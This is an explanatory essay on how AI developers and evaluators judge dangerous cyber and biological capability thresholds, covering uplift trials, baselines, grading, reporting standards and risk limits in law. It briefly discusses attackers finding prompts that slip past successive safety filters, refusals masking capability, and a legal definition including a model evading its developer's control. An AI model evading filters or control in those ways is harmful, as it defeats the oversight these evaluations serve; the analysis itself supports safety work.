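Cyber evaluators can let a model attempt a whole attack in a simulation, which makes both failure and success more informative. In July 2026, OpenAI concluded that its GPT-5.6 models had not reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. The models could find flaws and produce parts of an attack, but could not complete attacks on hardened targets by themselves.

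A month later, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for its next model, Astra, citing internal tests from the previous few days and expert assessments. On 1 September, it rated the model Critical. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), the rating followed weeks of testing.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* explains the rating in words close to the framework's definition of Critical, again without stating how many systems the model can attack. Successful attacks in tests presumably informed the rating, but readers can't tell how many were enough.

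OpenAI could reach a positive verdict here because its tests resembled the dangerous act much more closely than a virology exam does, and because it didn't have to estimate how much a novice would benefit.

OpenAI released the model despite the rating. It strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions, whether caused by misuse or by the model's own behaviour. It also isolated its internal systems more strictly and encrypted saved copies of the model.

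### GPT-6.2: results without a limit

By November 2026, OpenAI was running a biological test but had not yet set an indicative threshold for concerning uplift on it. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of the test, a simulation in which GPT-6.2 Astra had to plan and carry out several weeks of laboratory work on three harmless organisms without guidance. OpenAI could use the result to inform a judgement, but no score could put the model over a limit.

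Another exercise produced a qualitative judgement. Two leading experts in pandemic science used short, open-ended prompts to try to obtain dangerous ideas from a version of the model without safeguards. They concluded that it struggled to combine known concepts into new threats, a weakness that Anthropic had also found in Mythos 5. The prompts imitated those of an adversary without specialised knowledge, so the exercise is weaker evidence about what an expert could obtain.

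### Is precaution without proof justified?

In a social media thread that Fortune quoted, Boaz Barak of OpenAI argued that releasing ChatGPT agent without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible", even though nobody could say for sure that the agent was dangerous. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, also recommends the precautionary rating as a model for other developers.

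Safeguards can be worth their cost even when a developer does not know whether a model has crossed a threshold. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model is dangerous, that a dangerous model would cause an expected $10 billion of damage, and that safeguards costing $100 million would prevent 80% of it. The safeguards would then prevent $400 million of expected damage, and they would be worthwhile as long as the chance of danger was above 1.25%.

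The argument weakens as precautions become more expensive. If the only way to prevent the same damage were a pause that cost $5 billion, the chance of danger would have to be above 62.5% to justify it. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic committed in the first version of its policy to pause if it could not introduce adequate safeguards before a model reached the next level. Anthropic found the cost of ASL-3 reasonable, but warned in February 2026 that a single company might be unable to provide the protections its earlier policy envisaged for higher levels.

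Even relatively light safeguards burden legitimate users. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it prioritized classifiers that were hard to evade and covered a broad range of requests, and left improving their precision until later. A biologist's harmless question can therefore go to a weaker model because the developer is uncertain about the risk.

Precaution can also make it less urgent to find out whether a model is dangerous. In the Mythos 5 card, Anthropic says it may analyse a threshold in less detail if it already has the necessary safeguards in place, because the answer then matters less to its assessment of the risk. This is a sensible use of its time, but outsiders learn less about the model.

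The decision then depends on whether the safeguards work, which can be just as hard to check from outside. The post *ChatGPT Agent* criticizes OpenAI for not saying whether it had introduced the security controls required for a High model. It also considers the standard so vague that outsiders could hardly disprove a claim to have met it.

### Do developers reinterpret the thresholds?

Critics often complain that developers change what their commitments mean once a model comes close to triggering them. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* cites a promise in Anthropic's 2023 policy to define ASL-4, the next set of safeguards, by the time it reached ASL-3. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 without having publicly defined ASL-4, yet announced that the model did not need ASL-4. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024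 revision had changed how the levels worked.

That revision came seven months before Claude Opus 4's release, so Anthropic did not rewrite this commitment after seeing the model's results. Anthropic had also defined the capability threshold for the next level, which concerned help to state weapons programmes, and could test the model against it. But it had not publicly described the safeguards it would have applied if the model had crossed that threshold.

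Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dates version 3.3, which changed the threshold for novel weapons, to 26 May 2026, two weeks before the Mythos 5 system card. A model could meet the corresponding threshold in the 2025 policy by substantially accelerating the work of a state programme. Anthropic thought that Mythos 5 could probably accelerate expert teams and materially improve their chances of success, so it would have been harder to judge the model below the 2025 threshold than below the new one.

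The dates do not prove that the results led to the change, and Anthropic said it made the change to match the threat better. The company also added safeguards after judging the model to be below the new threshold, which it would probably not have done if it had only wanted to avoid the consequences of crossing it. It could have addressed the suspicion more fully by publishing its judgment under both the old and the new wording.

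Labels can also change meaning when the threshold stays the same. In June, Anthropic wrote that it treated Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities. In September, it wrote that it judged Mythos 5.1 to have them. The wording changed from describing a precaution to describing a finding, but Anthropic did not explain the difference in the summary of the September card. OpenAI's High rating is similarly ambiguous, because it can mean that a model has High capability or that OpenAI has chosen to treat it that way.

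### Warning levels with margins fixed in advance

The existing thresholds make it easier to justify "not crossed" than "crossed", so verdicts can lean towards "not crossed" even when developers act in good faith. To show that a model has reached CB-2, a developer needs evidence about almost the whole process of developing a novel weapon, but to conclude that it hasn't, the developer only needs to identify one important part that the model can't do.

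One proposal is to keep the thresholds as final limits and add warning levels below them. Each level would cover one bottleneck, such as designing an agent or correcting a failed experiment. It would depend on something the developer can measure, such as how long people take to finish a task or how many errors an expert has to correct. The developer would decide in advance which result triggers which safeguard, so it could no longer dismiss partial evidence because another part of the process was missing.

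For example, a developer might believe that a model would be dangerous if it made advanced biological design ten times faster. To leave a safety margin, it could commit to restricting access at five times. The crop exercise with Mythos 5 suggested a speedup of about 36 times (two working days with AI, against an average estimate of 72.5 without it). This rule would have required Anthropic to restrict access, which it chose to do anyway. Before relying on this result, though, the developer would want a test with more than the exercise's six teams and a comparison group without AI.

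Anthropic's marks for notable performance and OpenAI's indicative thresholds are already similar to warning levels, except that reaching them does not automatically trigger a particular safeguard. If it did, small flaws in a test would matter more. For example, a trigger at 0.80 on the first virology task would have applied the safeguard to Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview but not to the more capable Mythos 5. A developer could avoid this by assuming that each new model has reached every level its predecessors reached, unless strong evidence shows otherwise.

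Anthropic abandoned its "scaling buffer", which is a reason not to trust such margins too much. But the buffer required the company to predict how much more dangerous further training would make a model, while developers can base a warning level on results they have already observed. A warning level would still give little notice if a model passed several levels at once. OpenAI judged GPT-5.6 to be below Critical in July and Astra to have reached it by the beginning of September, so developers would need to test during training as well as before release.

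The safeguards could become more demanding with each level. A developer might respond to the first level with more tests and closer monitoring, and restrict access only at a later one. A false alarm at the first level would then lead to a few weeks of work, and the developer could still require much stronger evidence before a pause.

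## Would two evaluators reach the same verdict on the same model?

In October 2023, the UK government's *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* listed practices that companies could adopt. One was to tie thresholds to specific, testable observations, making them clear enough that "multiple observers with access to the same information would agree" on whether a model has reached one. Raman and colleagues adopted this standard with a small change, writing that evaluators with access to the same *resources* should agree.

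Two evaluators with the same information are looking at the same results, so they can disagree only about what the results mean. If they instead have the same resources, each may run their own tests and get different results too. Most developers' thresholds don't meet even the same-information version of the standard, because they don't specify, for example, how much help counts as "significant".

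Under the second version, two evaluators could disagree even if the threshold were precise. Suppose the limit is an average gain of 25 percentage points, and a model's true effect is to raise novices' success rate from 20% to 40%. Two evaluators run identical trials with 100 people in each group. By chance, a little over a fifth of such trials will show a gain of 25 points or more, so the evaluators will reach opposite verdicts about a third of the time. With 400 people in each group, they would disagree about 11% of the time.

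The UK guidance also acknowledges that developers are unlikely to find a set of tests that reliably detects every risk. It suggests considering other evidence too, such as expert forecasts and unexpected observations during testing. The extra evidence makes an assessment more thorough but gives two evaluators more to disagree about.

### Small steps that add up

Evaluators can also disagree about the same results because they use different baselines. Suppose 10% of novices succeed at a laboratory task with internet search alone, and each of five new AI models adds 6 percentage points. Each developer runs a trial with 100 people per group and compares its model with the best alternative available at the time.

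| Model | Success rate | Gain over the previous best option | p-value for that gain | Gain over search alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16% | 6 points | 0.21 | 6 points |
| B | 22% | 6 points | 0.28 | 12 points |
| C | 28% | 6 points | 0.33 | 18 points |
| D | 34% | 6 points | 0.36 | 24 points |
| E | 40% | 6 points | 0.38 | 30 points |

None of the developers finds a statistically significant gain, and each gain is far below the Berkeley group's 25-point limit. Yet novices with model E are four times as likely to succeed as novices with search alone.

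Three evaluators could agree on every number in the table and still disagree about model E. The first compares it with search alone and finds a gain of 30 points, which puts the model over the limit. The second fixes the baseline at the year when model B was the best available and finds a gain of 18 points. The third compares it with model D and finds a gain of 6 points.

Larger trials would not solve this problem, because a confirmed gain of 6 points would still be under the limit. The developer of model A would have a good chance of confirming its gain with about 500 people in each group, and the developer of model E would need about 1,000.

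A fixed baseline prevents the drift but is hard to recreate. Nobody can give participants the internet of 2021 because web pages have changed, and participants may also have learned from AI models since then. Researchers in the novice trials switched off AI-generated answers in the search engine, but that doesn't restore the web of an earlier year.

### Should developers compare their models with rivals?

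The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a small trial in which novices tried to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus, using either Beam before its launch or Kimi K3, a rival model. The average score was 6.6 with Kimi K3 and 0.4 with Beam.

This is good evidence that, for the one virus tested, Beam would add little to what novices can already get from Kimi K3. But comparing two AI models can't show how much either of them helps. The comparison would also have favoured Beam if its average had been 6.0 and novices with internet search alone had scored close to zero.

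The case for using rival models as the baseline is that withholding a model prevents only the harm it would add to what other models already make possible. If attackers can already use model D, withholding model E lowers their success rate from 40% to 34%, not to 10%. Society also loses whatever good model E would have done. Raman and colleagues accept that comparing a model with others can be valuable for judging what its release adds.

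They object to using it as the only comparison, because total risk could then grow exponentially. For example, if each release raises the risk by 20% over the last, it will be about 2.5 times as high after five releases and 6 times after ten. They also argue that one unmitigated risk does not justify taking another.

The objection is most convincing for open-weight models. Suppose model D is available only through its developer's servers, and the developer withdraws it after criminals misuse it. Model E's developer can also withdraw its model if it is closed, but if the weights are public, attackers keep a tool that gives them a 40% success rate, even though the comparison that justified its release no longer applies. Model E then also becomes a permanent part of the baseline for the next developer.

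Evaluators could report a model's gain over both current rivals and a fixed baseline. The gain over rivals helps show what would change if a developer released the model today, and the gain over the baseline shows how far the whole industry has moved. For an open-weight release, the fixed baseline should decide the verdict, because the developer can't undo the release if the comparison with rivals goes out of date.

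### Different participants and graders

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an essay from the Washington policy institute CSIS, compares an attacker's resources to a ladder and the point at which an attack becomes feasible to a gate. AI adds rungs, but people start with ladders of different heights, so the same model may bring a trained biologist to the gate and leave a novice far below it. An evaluator who recruits biology students and one who recruits English graduates could therefore reach opposite verdicts, and both could be right about the people they tested.

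For this reason, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* recommends reporting uplift separately for each group of users. State programmes may gain less in relative terms because they are already capable, but a small improvement could matter more since they have the specialists and laboratories to use it.

The same review warns against comparing uplift estimates from different kinds of study. CSIS contrasts a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol for recovering a virus with Active Site's laboratory trial, which found no significant effect on completing the work. An evaluator who relied on the first study would be much more worried than one who relied on the second.

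The time limit can raise or lower the measured uplift. Zhang and colleagues gave novices up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. With only one hour, people with AI models might have had too little time to check the answers. But the shorter limit might have hurt people searching by hand even more, which would have made the measured uplift larger.

Even with the same participants and time limit, one panel of experts may mark more strictly than another. Using an AI model as the grader is cheaper and lets evaluators apply the same marking everywhere, but it may make the same mistakes each time. Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities* that the accuracy of their automated grader needed more rigorous study. If one evaluator's grader is 5 points more generous than another's, a model that scores 78% with the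 stricter grader will score 83% with the other and exceed a limit of 80%.

One company can have the same problem with its own tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Update*, which mainly covers how well a model handles prohibited requests, warns that readers should generally not compare its results directly with scores from earlier system cards, because the company's graders, datasets and policies change over time.

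### Tools, attempts and refusals

Two evaluators can also get different scores from the same questions if they have the model answer them in different ways. *Toward a Better Evaluations Ecosystem*, a forum post, gives examples from general benchmarks. On AIME, a mathematics competition, OpenAI used o1's most common answer from 64 attempts at each problem, but o3's from only 8. OpenAI later seems to have dropped the majority vote and let the model use tools.

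Suppose a model answers a question correctly 60% of the time and gives the same wrong answer the rest of the time. Taking the majority answer from 9 independent attempts raises its chance of being right to 73%, and taking it from 65 raises the chance to about 95%. An evaluator with a limit of 80% would therefore pass the model when using one or 9 attempts but fail the same model when using 65.

Refusals can hide capability. SecureBio, a non-profit, combines several biology benchmarks into a single index. Its *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* reports that some newer models score lower on this index than older ones from the same family because their developers have added safeguards that refuse risky questions. For example, a new model that refuses 40% of questions and answers 80% of the rest correctly would score 48%, lower than an older model that never refuses and gets 60% right.

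An outsider who tested only the public version could conclude that the newer model was less dangerous, while a developer with a version that never refuses would conclude the opposite. Raman and colleagues therefore recommend giving red teams a version that doesn't require jailbreaking.

Outside testers may also see a model before it is finished. In one pre-release assessment, SecureBio received two versions and ran four question-and-answer tests on the newer one. If a developer keeps training the model after such an assessment, the verdict may not apply to the version it releases.

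Some evaluators lack access to certain tests. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) used public benchmarks, without access to more hazardous private datasets such as the Virology Capabilities Test and without comprehensive uplift studies. It found that most of the models it tested exceeded a threshold based on expert performance.

Public tests can be easier to pass. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* compares the virology test with LAB-Bench, a public benchmark that appears more artificial and less challenging. In one part of LAB-Bench, models must find errors that the designers inserted into published protocols, although an attacker could look up the correct protocol. An evaluator limited to public tests may judge a model expert-level when an evaluator with access to the private virology test would not.

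### Two organisations, one model

OpenAI and SecureBio both tested o3 on the Virology Capabilities Test and got different results. OpenAI used a format with one correct answer to each question, and both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%. SecureBio later tested both models in the format it recommends, which requires models to identify every correct answer. o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) suggests that the easier format may have been too saturated to distinguish between the two models. OpenAI had also used an early set of questions that differed slightly from the final one, so the format may not explain the whole difference.

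OpenAI's result suggested that o3 was no better than o1 at this kind of virology, while SecureBio's suggested that it was meaningfully better. This disagreement would matter to a developer who considers a new model safe partly because it performs like an older one. It would not change the outcome under a rule that flags any model scoring above the experts' average of 22%, because both organisations' scores for o3 are far above that. However, the experts took the harder version of the test, so only SecureBio's score can be fairly compared with theirs.

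In 2026, Anthropic and the US government disagreed about whether Claude Fable 5's safeguards were good enough. After Anthropic released the model to the public, officials feared that people could get around its safeguards and raised the concern in informal talks, according to SecureBio. The Commerce Department reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals from the model, and the company responded by withdrawing it worldwide. The department later lifted its restrictions but kept the right to reimpose them.

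The two sides may have had different evidence, or they may have had the same evidence but tolerated different amounts of risk. If they had agreed on a test and a limit in advance, they could have found out which.

### What better reporting can fix

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for how developers should report chemical and biological benchmarks. The standard has 28 criteria, and a report gets one point for each it meets and half a point for each it partly meets.

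Many of the criteria cover differences that lead evaluators to disagree. A developer must specify which version of the model it tested, which safeguards were active, how it tried to get the model's best performance and how often human graders agreed. It must also describe the people whose scores serve as the human baseline and state which results would have changed its conclusion. If details could help an attacker, the developer can show them to an independent organisation, which confirms in the report that it has seen them.

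Reed and colleagues applied 23 of the criteria to three reports from spring 2025, on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Eight criteria were fully met by at least one report, another eight were only partly met by at least one, and the remaining seven were met by none. The results were worse for individual tests. On any single test, the Gemini report fully or partly met at most 5 of the 19 applicable criteria, and the Claude report at most 11 of 23.

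None of the reports included an example question or the full details of how the developer had prompted the model and equipped it with tools. None specified concretely what evidence would have changed its conclusion. Without that criterion, a second evaluator could repeat a test exactly and still not know whether the new result should change the verdict.

A missing baseline can also make a result look less worrying. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores, the model was ahead of the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly level with them on the other three. (On one of the tests, the experts had again taken a harder version than the model.)

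Applying the standard takes judgement too. For most of the tests, two analysts scored the report independently. The three authors then discussed the disagreements and settled a few by majority vote. All three had helped write STREAM, so other readers might well disagree more often. If readers find it hard to agree on whether a report describes its graders adequately, they will find it harder to agree on whether a model's help is "meaningful".

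STREAM covers only how well tests are reported. A poor test can receive full marks if the developer describes it well enough for readers to see its faults. The first version also leaves out red-team exercises and uplift trials, which developers have used to make some of their most difficult decisions.

A reporting standard can't help if a developer publishes nothing. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists at least ten biological and chemical evaluations of Claude Opus 4 by Anthropic and none of R1 by DeepSeek.

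### Can cheap scores predict expert ratings?

The tests that are easiest to repeat tend to be the least realistic. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes automated tests as broad and reproducible but poor at capturing the back-and-forth of real misuse. Red teams can capture more of it, but another team might ask the model different questions.

*Benchmark Early and Red Team Often* (Barrett et al., 2024), the source of the Berkeley group's advice to begin with benchmarks, also proposes a way to connect benchmarks with red teaming. Researchers would run both kinds of test on many models and check how well the benchmark scores predict the experts' ratings. If the scores predict the ratings well, an evaluator who cannot afford a red team could use them to estimate what one would find.

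Suppose red teams examine 40 models and find that 8 give dangerous help. Seven of those 8 score above 50% on a benchmark, as do 10 of the other 32. A developer who red-teamed only the models scoring above 50% would examine 17 instead of 40, but would miss one dangerous model. A lower cut-off might catch that model but require more red-teaming. Without such data, a developer can only guess where to set the cut-off.

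The researchers would also need to know how closely the red teams agree. If two teams' ratings of the same models correlate at 0.5, even a benchmark that measured the underlying danger perfectly would correlate at only about 0.7 with one team's ratings. A weak correlation between the benchmark and the ratings could therefore come from unreliable ratings rather than a poor benchmark.

It is unclear whether anyone has carried out the comparison on a large scale. Developers have published both kinds of result for individual models, but a handful of models is too few to estimate the relationship well. A related idea was still only a proposal in March 2026, when *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) suggested predicting uplift from benchmark scores with the formula

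U ≈ β₁BM₁ + β₂BM₂ + … + βₙBMₙ

U is the uplift, each BM is a benchmark score, and each β is the change in uplift associated with one more point on that benchmark, estimated from past trials. Suppose β is 0.3 for a test of laboratory troubleshooting and 0.1 for a test of protocol writing. If a new model scores 20 points higher than its predecessor on troubleshooting and 10 points higher on protocol writing, predicted uplift rises by 7 points. The developer would run a new human trial if the predicted uplift exceeded a limit set in advance, and otherwise only as an occasional check.

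The formula needs data from more trials than the number of benchmarks it uses. Few uplift trials exist, and they used different tasks, participants and baselines, so researchers can't simply pool them. Saturated benchmarks are also a problem, because the predicted uplift would stop rising once the scores did, so researchers would have to build the formula on the hard tasks that, as Ellison and colleagues found, still separate the models.

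Red teams could help supply new tests. *Why we recommend risk assessments over evaluations for AI-enabled biological tools (BTs)*, a post by Smith, Rose and colleagues, describes a cycle in which a red team finds that a model can give a certain kind of harmful information, and researchers turn this finding into an automated test for later models. If a model does well on the test, red-teamers look for similar information in other areas. The cycle makes past discoveries repeatable, but it does not show how closely the automated scores follow the experts' overall judgement.

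### Common guidance and outside testers

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) updated its guidance, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, in 2025. CSIS describes the guidance as taking a marginal-risk approach. If all evaluators took this approach, they would at least not confuse a high benchmark score with a large increase in danger.

But evaluators using this approach may still choose different baselines. An attacker's existing tools now include other AI models, so one evaluator may compare model E with model D while another compares it with search alone. CSIS recommends that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation coordinate the development of separate protocols for testing novices, experts, organisations and states with and without the model. A shared protocol could specify both the baseline and the participants.

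Outside testers can remove other differences by examining several companies' models in the same way. SecureBio argues that two models' scores are comparable only if the evaluator uses the same test and configuration for both. The UK's AI Security Institute has come close to this in cybersecurity by running models from both Anthropic and OpenAI on the same simulated networks.

According to SecureBio, developers give outside testers different amounts of access, often decide what the testers may examine, and do not have to act on the findings. SecureBio wants the US government to require independent biological evaluations for any model the government buys or deploys. SecureBio tests models itself, so it could benefit from this rule, but its account of uneven access is a good reason not to treat every outside verdict as fully independent.

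Government institutes may be able to see details that a developer can't safely publish. Reed and colleagues note that several developers already share information about their evaluations with such institutes, and cite NIST's pre-release evaluation of OpenAI's o1.

If two institutes design and run a test together, they pool their expertise but produce only one verdict. To find out whether that verdict is reproducible, they would have to test the same version of the model separately against the same limit, then compare their conclusions.

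They would also have to repeat this for many models and look beyond the overall rate of agreement. Suppose two institutes each test the same 20 models, each judges two of them to be over the limit, and they agree on 18 of the 20, or 90%. If each had picked its two models at random, they would still have agreed on 82% on average. And they agreed on only one of the three models that at least one of them judged to be over the limit.

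## Who should set the tolerable level of risk, and on what scale?

Two institutes could agree about every model and still both apply a limit that tolerates too much danger, or too little. Suppose everyone knew that releasing a certain model would add a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of an attack that kills 10,000 people. That is an average of ten deaths a year, and more testing could not show whether that number is acceptable.

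The tolerable level of risk depends partly on the model's benefits. If the model was expected to cause ten deaths a year but also saved 500 lives a year by speeding up medical research, someone who only counted lives would release it, for a net gain of 490. Others could object that the victims never agreed to the exchange, or that one disaster with 10,000 deaths is worse than the same number of deaths spread over a thousand years. The developer may also be able to release the model with safeguards. If these cut the expected deaths from ten to one and the lives saved from 500 to 495, the net gain would rise to 494.

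### From a tolerated risk to a permitted uplift

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes a way for companies to make their judgement of tolerable risk explicit. A company would first define a risk threshold, for example a limit on how much an AI model may add to the yearly probability of a given number of deaths. It would then use a risk model to find the capability threshold, the level of capability at which the risk would exceed that limit. It would base release decisions mainly on the capability threshold, because test results are much less uncertain than estimates of risk.

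Invented figures show how the steps fit together. Suppose a government tolerates an added probability of 1 in 1,000 a year that novices with a model carry out an attack with more than 1,000 deaths. Two groups of novices attempt such an attack each year, and 1% of the groups that succeed at the laboratory work also complete everything else. The added yearly probability is then roughly 2 × uplift × 0.01, where the uplift is the increase in the success rate at the laboratory work. The limit follows by division:

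permitted uplift = 0.001 / (2 × 0.01) = 0.05

So the company would write an uplift of 5 percentage points at this laboratory task into its framework as a capability threshold.

If safeguards stop 80% of the groups from getting the model's help, the permitted uplift rises to 25 points, which is also the limit that Raman and colleagues propose. The company could therefore require these safeguards from 5 points of uplift and refuse to release the model above 25 points unless it had better ones.

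The limit on uplift also depends on how many kinds of attack the risk threshold covers. If the 1 in 1,000 threshold is split equally among five kinds, each gets 1 in 5,000, and the permitted uplift without safeguards drops to 1 point. As with Righetti's estimates, the limit depends heavily on how many people attempt an attack.

When AI worsens an existing danger, Koessler and colleagues usually prefer to limit the increase in risk, but they want that increase stated in absolute terms. They note that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

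### What does a company gain from the calculation?

Consistency is one reason for a company to derive its capability threshold from a risk limit instead of choosing 5 points directly, even though the estimates are so unreliable. A company that states its limits for biological and cyber attacks in the same unit, such as expected deaths, can check whether it tolerates more risk from one than from the other. If it chooses the capability thresholds separately, it may tolerate different levels of risk without intending to.

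Another reason is that a risk limit set in advance makes it harder for a company to decide, once a model is finished, that its risk is acceptable. The limit also leaves the company free to choose its safeguards and to replace them when it finds cheaper or more effective ones.

However, such a limit gives companies an incentive to produce low estimates. In the invented case, a company that wanted a limit of 10 points would only have to argue that one group a year attempts the attack. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates, or that companies bring in outside assessors and ask each about only one step of the attack. Dividing the steps this way makes it harder for an assessor to aim for a particular total, although the company may still choose the steps and the assessors.

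For now, they want risk thresholds to inform decisions, not determine them. A company could keep a capability threshold that seems too lenient if it had good reasons to distrust the risk estimate, or if the capability had large benefits. This is sensible given the quality of current estimates, but it gives companies back some of the discretion that a limit set in advance should remove. A compromise would be to attach a milder consequence to the risk threshold, so that a company that exceeded it might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more detailed tests, before going ahead.

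### How other industries state their limits

Regulators in several industries already set limits on risk as numbers. Koessler and colleagues collected examples:

| Activity | Harm | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| US aviation | A failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing | 1 in 1 billion per flight-hour |
| UK nuclear power | Death of a member of the public | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year, broadly acceptable below 1 in 1 million |
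| UK transport of dangerous substances | 1,000 deaths | Unacceptable at 1 in 10,000 per year, acceptable at 1 in 1 million |
| Swiss fixed installations and tunnels | 1,000 deaths | Unacceptable at 1 in 1 billion per year, acceptable at 1 in 100 billion |
| Dutch nuclear power | 10 × N deaths | 1 in 100,000 per year, divided by N² |

The British and Swiss limits for 1,000 deaths differ by a factor of 100,000. They apply to different activities, but a government that wanted to copy one of them for AI would have to explain why it chose that one.

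The Dutch formula sets disproportionately stricter limits for larger accidents. It allows a probability of 1 in 100,000 a year for an accident with 10 deaths, but only 1 in 1 billion for one with 1,000 deaths, so the limit becomes 10,000 times stricter when the number of deaths rises 100 times. For an epidemic with a million deaths, the same formula would allow 1 in 10¹⁵ a year, and no AI developer could demonstrate that its risk was that low.

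Even the more lenient British limits would be very strict in the invented case. If the government tolerated a probability of 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, the permitted uplift without safeguards would be 0.5 points. At 1 in 1 million, it would be 0.005 points. If 2% of novices succeed at the laboratory work without help, a trial would need about 12,000 people in each group to have a good chance of showing that a harmless model adds less than 0.5 points. No realistic trial could show that the uplift was low enough, so a developer would have to meet these limits mostly with safeguards.

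The limits also need a unit of exposure. Suppose 10,000 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year. At 1 in 1 billion per flight-hour, a given type of catastrophic failure would occur about once every 33 years across the fleet. AI has no obvious equivalent of a flight-hour. Koessler and colleagues suggest that 12 months might suit companies' planning, but point out that someone may need several years to develop a biological weapon, so a limit on harm within 12 months would miss it. The limits also need to specify an area. The US nuclear regulator considers people within 1 mile of a plant for individual risk and within 50 miles for risk to society, but an AI model can contribute to harm anywhere in the world.

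### Why attackers are different from failing parts

Engineers can make failure very unlikely by combining parts that fail independently. If two such safety systems each fail once in 1,000 uses, both fail together once in a million. The failure rates of two filters on an AI model may not multiply this way, because an attacker who gets past the first will look for a prompt that also gets past the second. Once somebody finds one, others can copy it, and both filters may fail repeatedly.

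Aviation regulators don't rely on component failure rates to deal with deliberate misuse. According to Raman and colleagues, the US regulator concentrates on hazards around access control, personnel screening and protection against unauthorised activities. The limit of 1 in 1 billion applies to equipment failure, whereas the closest comparison for a malicious user of AI is a hijacker.

AI regulators could still borrow the form of the nuclear limits by specifying a harm, a period and an area, even if they have to find the probability in another way.

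### Weighing benefits against risks

Most regulators seem to have copied their numbers from other industries or countries. Some looked at the risks people accept in everyday activities such as driving, and the US nuclear regulator compared nuclear power with coal. Koessler and colleagues single out maritime regulators for trying to compare costs and benefits systematically. These regulators used aviation revenue to estimate how much benefit society expects for each death it tolerates, then applied that ratio to shipping. The method would work poorly for AI, because a scientific advance can be worth far more to society than it earns the AI company.

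Many industries set two numerical limits on risk, an upper one that nobody may exceed and a lower one below which no further action is necessary. Between the two, the operator has to keep reducing the risk until the cost of reducing it further is "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. Critics call this principle vague. The phrase does require judgement, much as "significant" does in AI frameworks, but only for risks that fall between the two limits.

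Raman and colleagues call intolerable risks "absolute" and see no benefit that could justify accepting them. This is compatible with setting a more lenient limit for a more beneficial technology, as long as regulators consider the benefits when they set the limit and developers can't use those benefits to excuse exceeding it. Koessler and colleagues distinguish between these two uses of benefits. Raman and colleagues also want regulators to give guidance on weighing benefits against risks that are not yet intolerable.

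Whoever sets the limit also has to decide whether it is worse to be too strict, which deprives people of benefits, or too lenient, which may cause deaths. Harms that are harder to reverse justify a larger margin of safety, so the margin should be larger for an epidemic than for a data breach.

### The harm figures in law

California's SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces, applies to "catastrophic risk". It defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The model must have done one of three things:

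- given expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same figures, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The casualty figures in both states' laws replaced earlier ones. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed a draft of SB 53 that used 100 deaths, and the bill that first went to New York's governor used 100 serious injuries, according to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*.

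The table compares these figures with OpenAI's definition of severe harm and with the UK's National Risk Register, which the Frontier Model Forum cites as a precedent.

| Text | Deaths or injuries | Losses | Permitted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | No figure ("foreseeable and material" risk) |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | The same | The same | The same |
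| New York, earlier RAISE bill | 100 seriously injured | $1 billion | No figure ("unreasonable" risk) |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | No figure |
| UK National Risk Register, "catastrophic" | More than 1,000 dead | Tens of billions of pounds | None, because the category describes only severity |

A threshold in deaths or dollars defines which harms count, but doesn't set a tolerable probability for them. Suppose one model adds a 1-in-100 chance each year of a chemical attack with 60 deaths, and another adds a 1-in-10-million chance of the same attack. The attack is large enough to count under SB 53 in both cases, but whether each risk is "material" is open to interpretation, as is whether a model's help is "meaningful".

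The definition also leaves out some large harms. If criminals used a model in 5,000 ransomware attacks that each cost $500,000, the total damage would be $2.5 billion, but no single incident would come near $1 billion. The definition might also exclude these attacks if the criminals supervised the model.

SB 53 is more specific about the baseline. It excludes the risk from information a model provides if that information is publicly available in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a broadly trained, general-purpose AI model). A developer therefore can't claim this exclusion on the grounds that a rival's chatbot gives the same answer. This prevents some of the drift in the baseline that occurs when each company compares its model with the latest competing one.

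### Who sets the thresholds under these laws?

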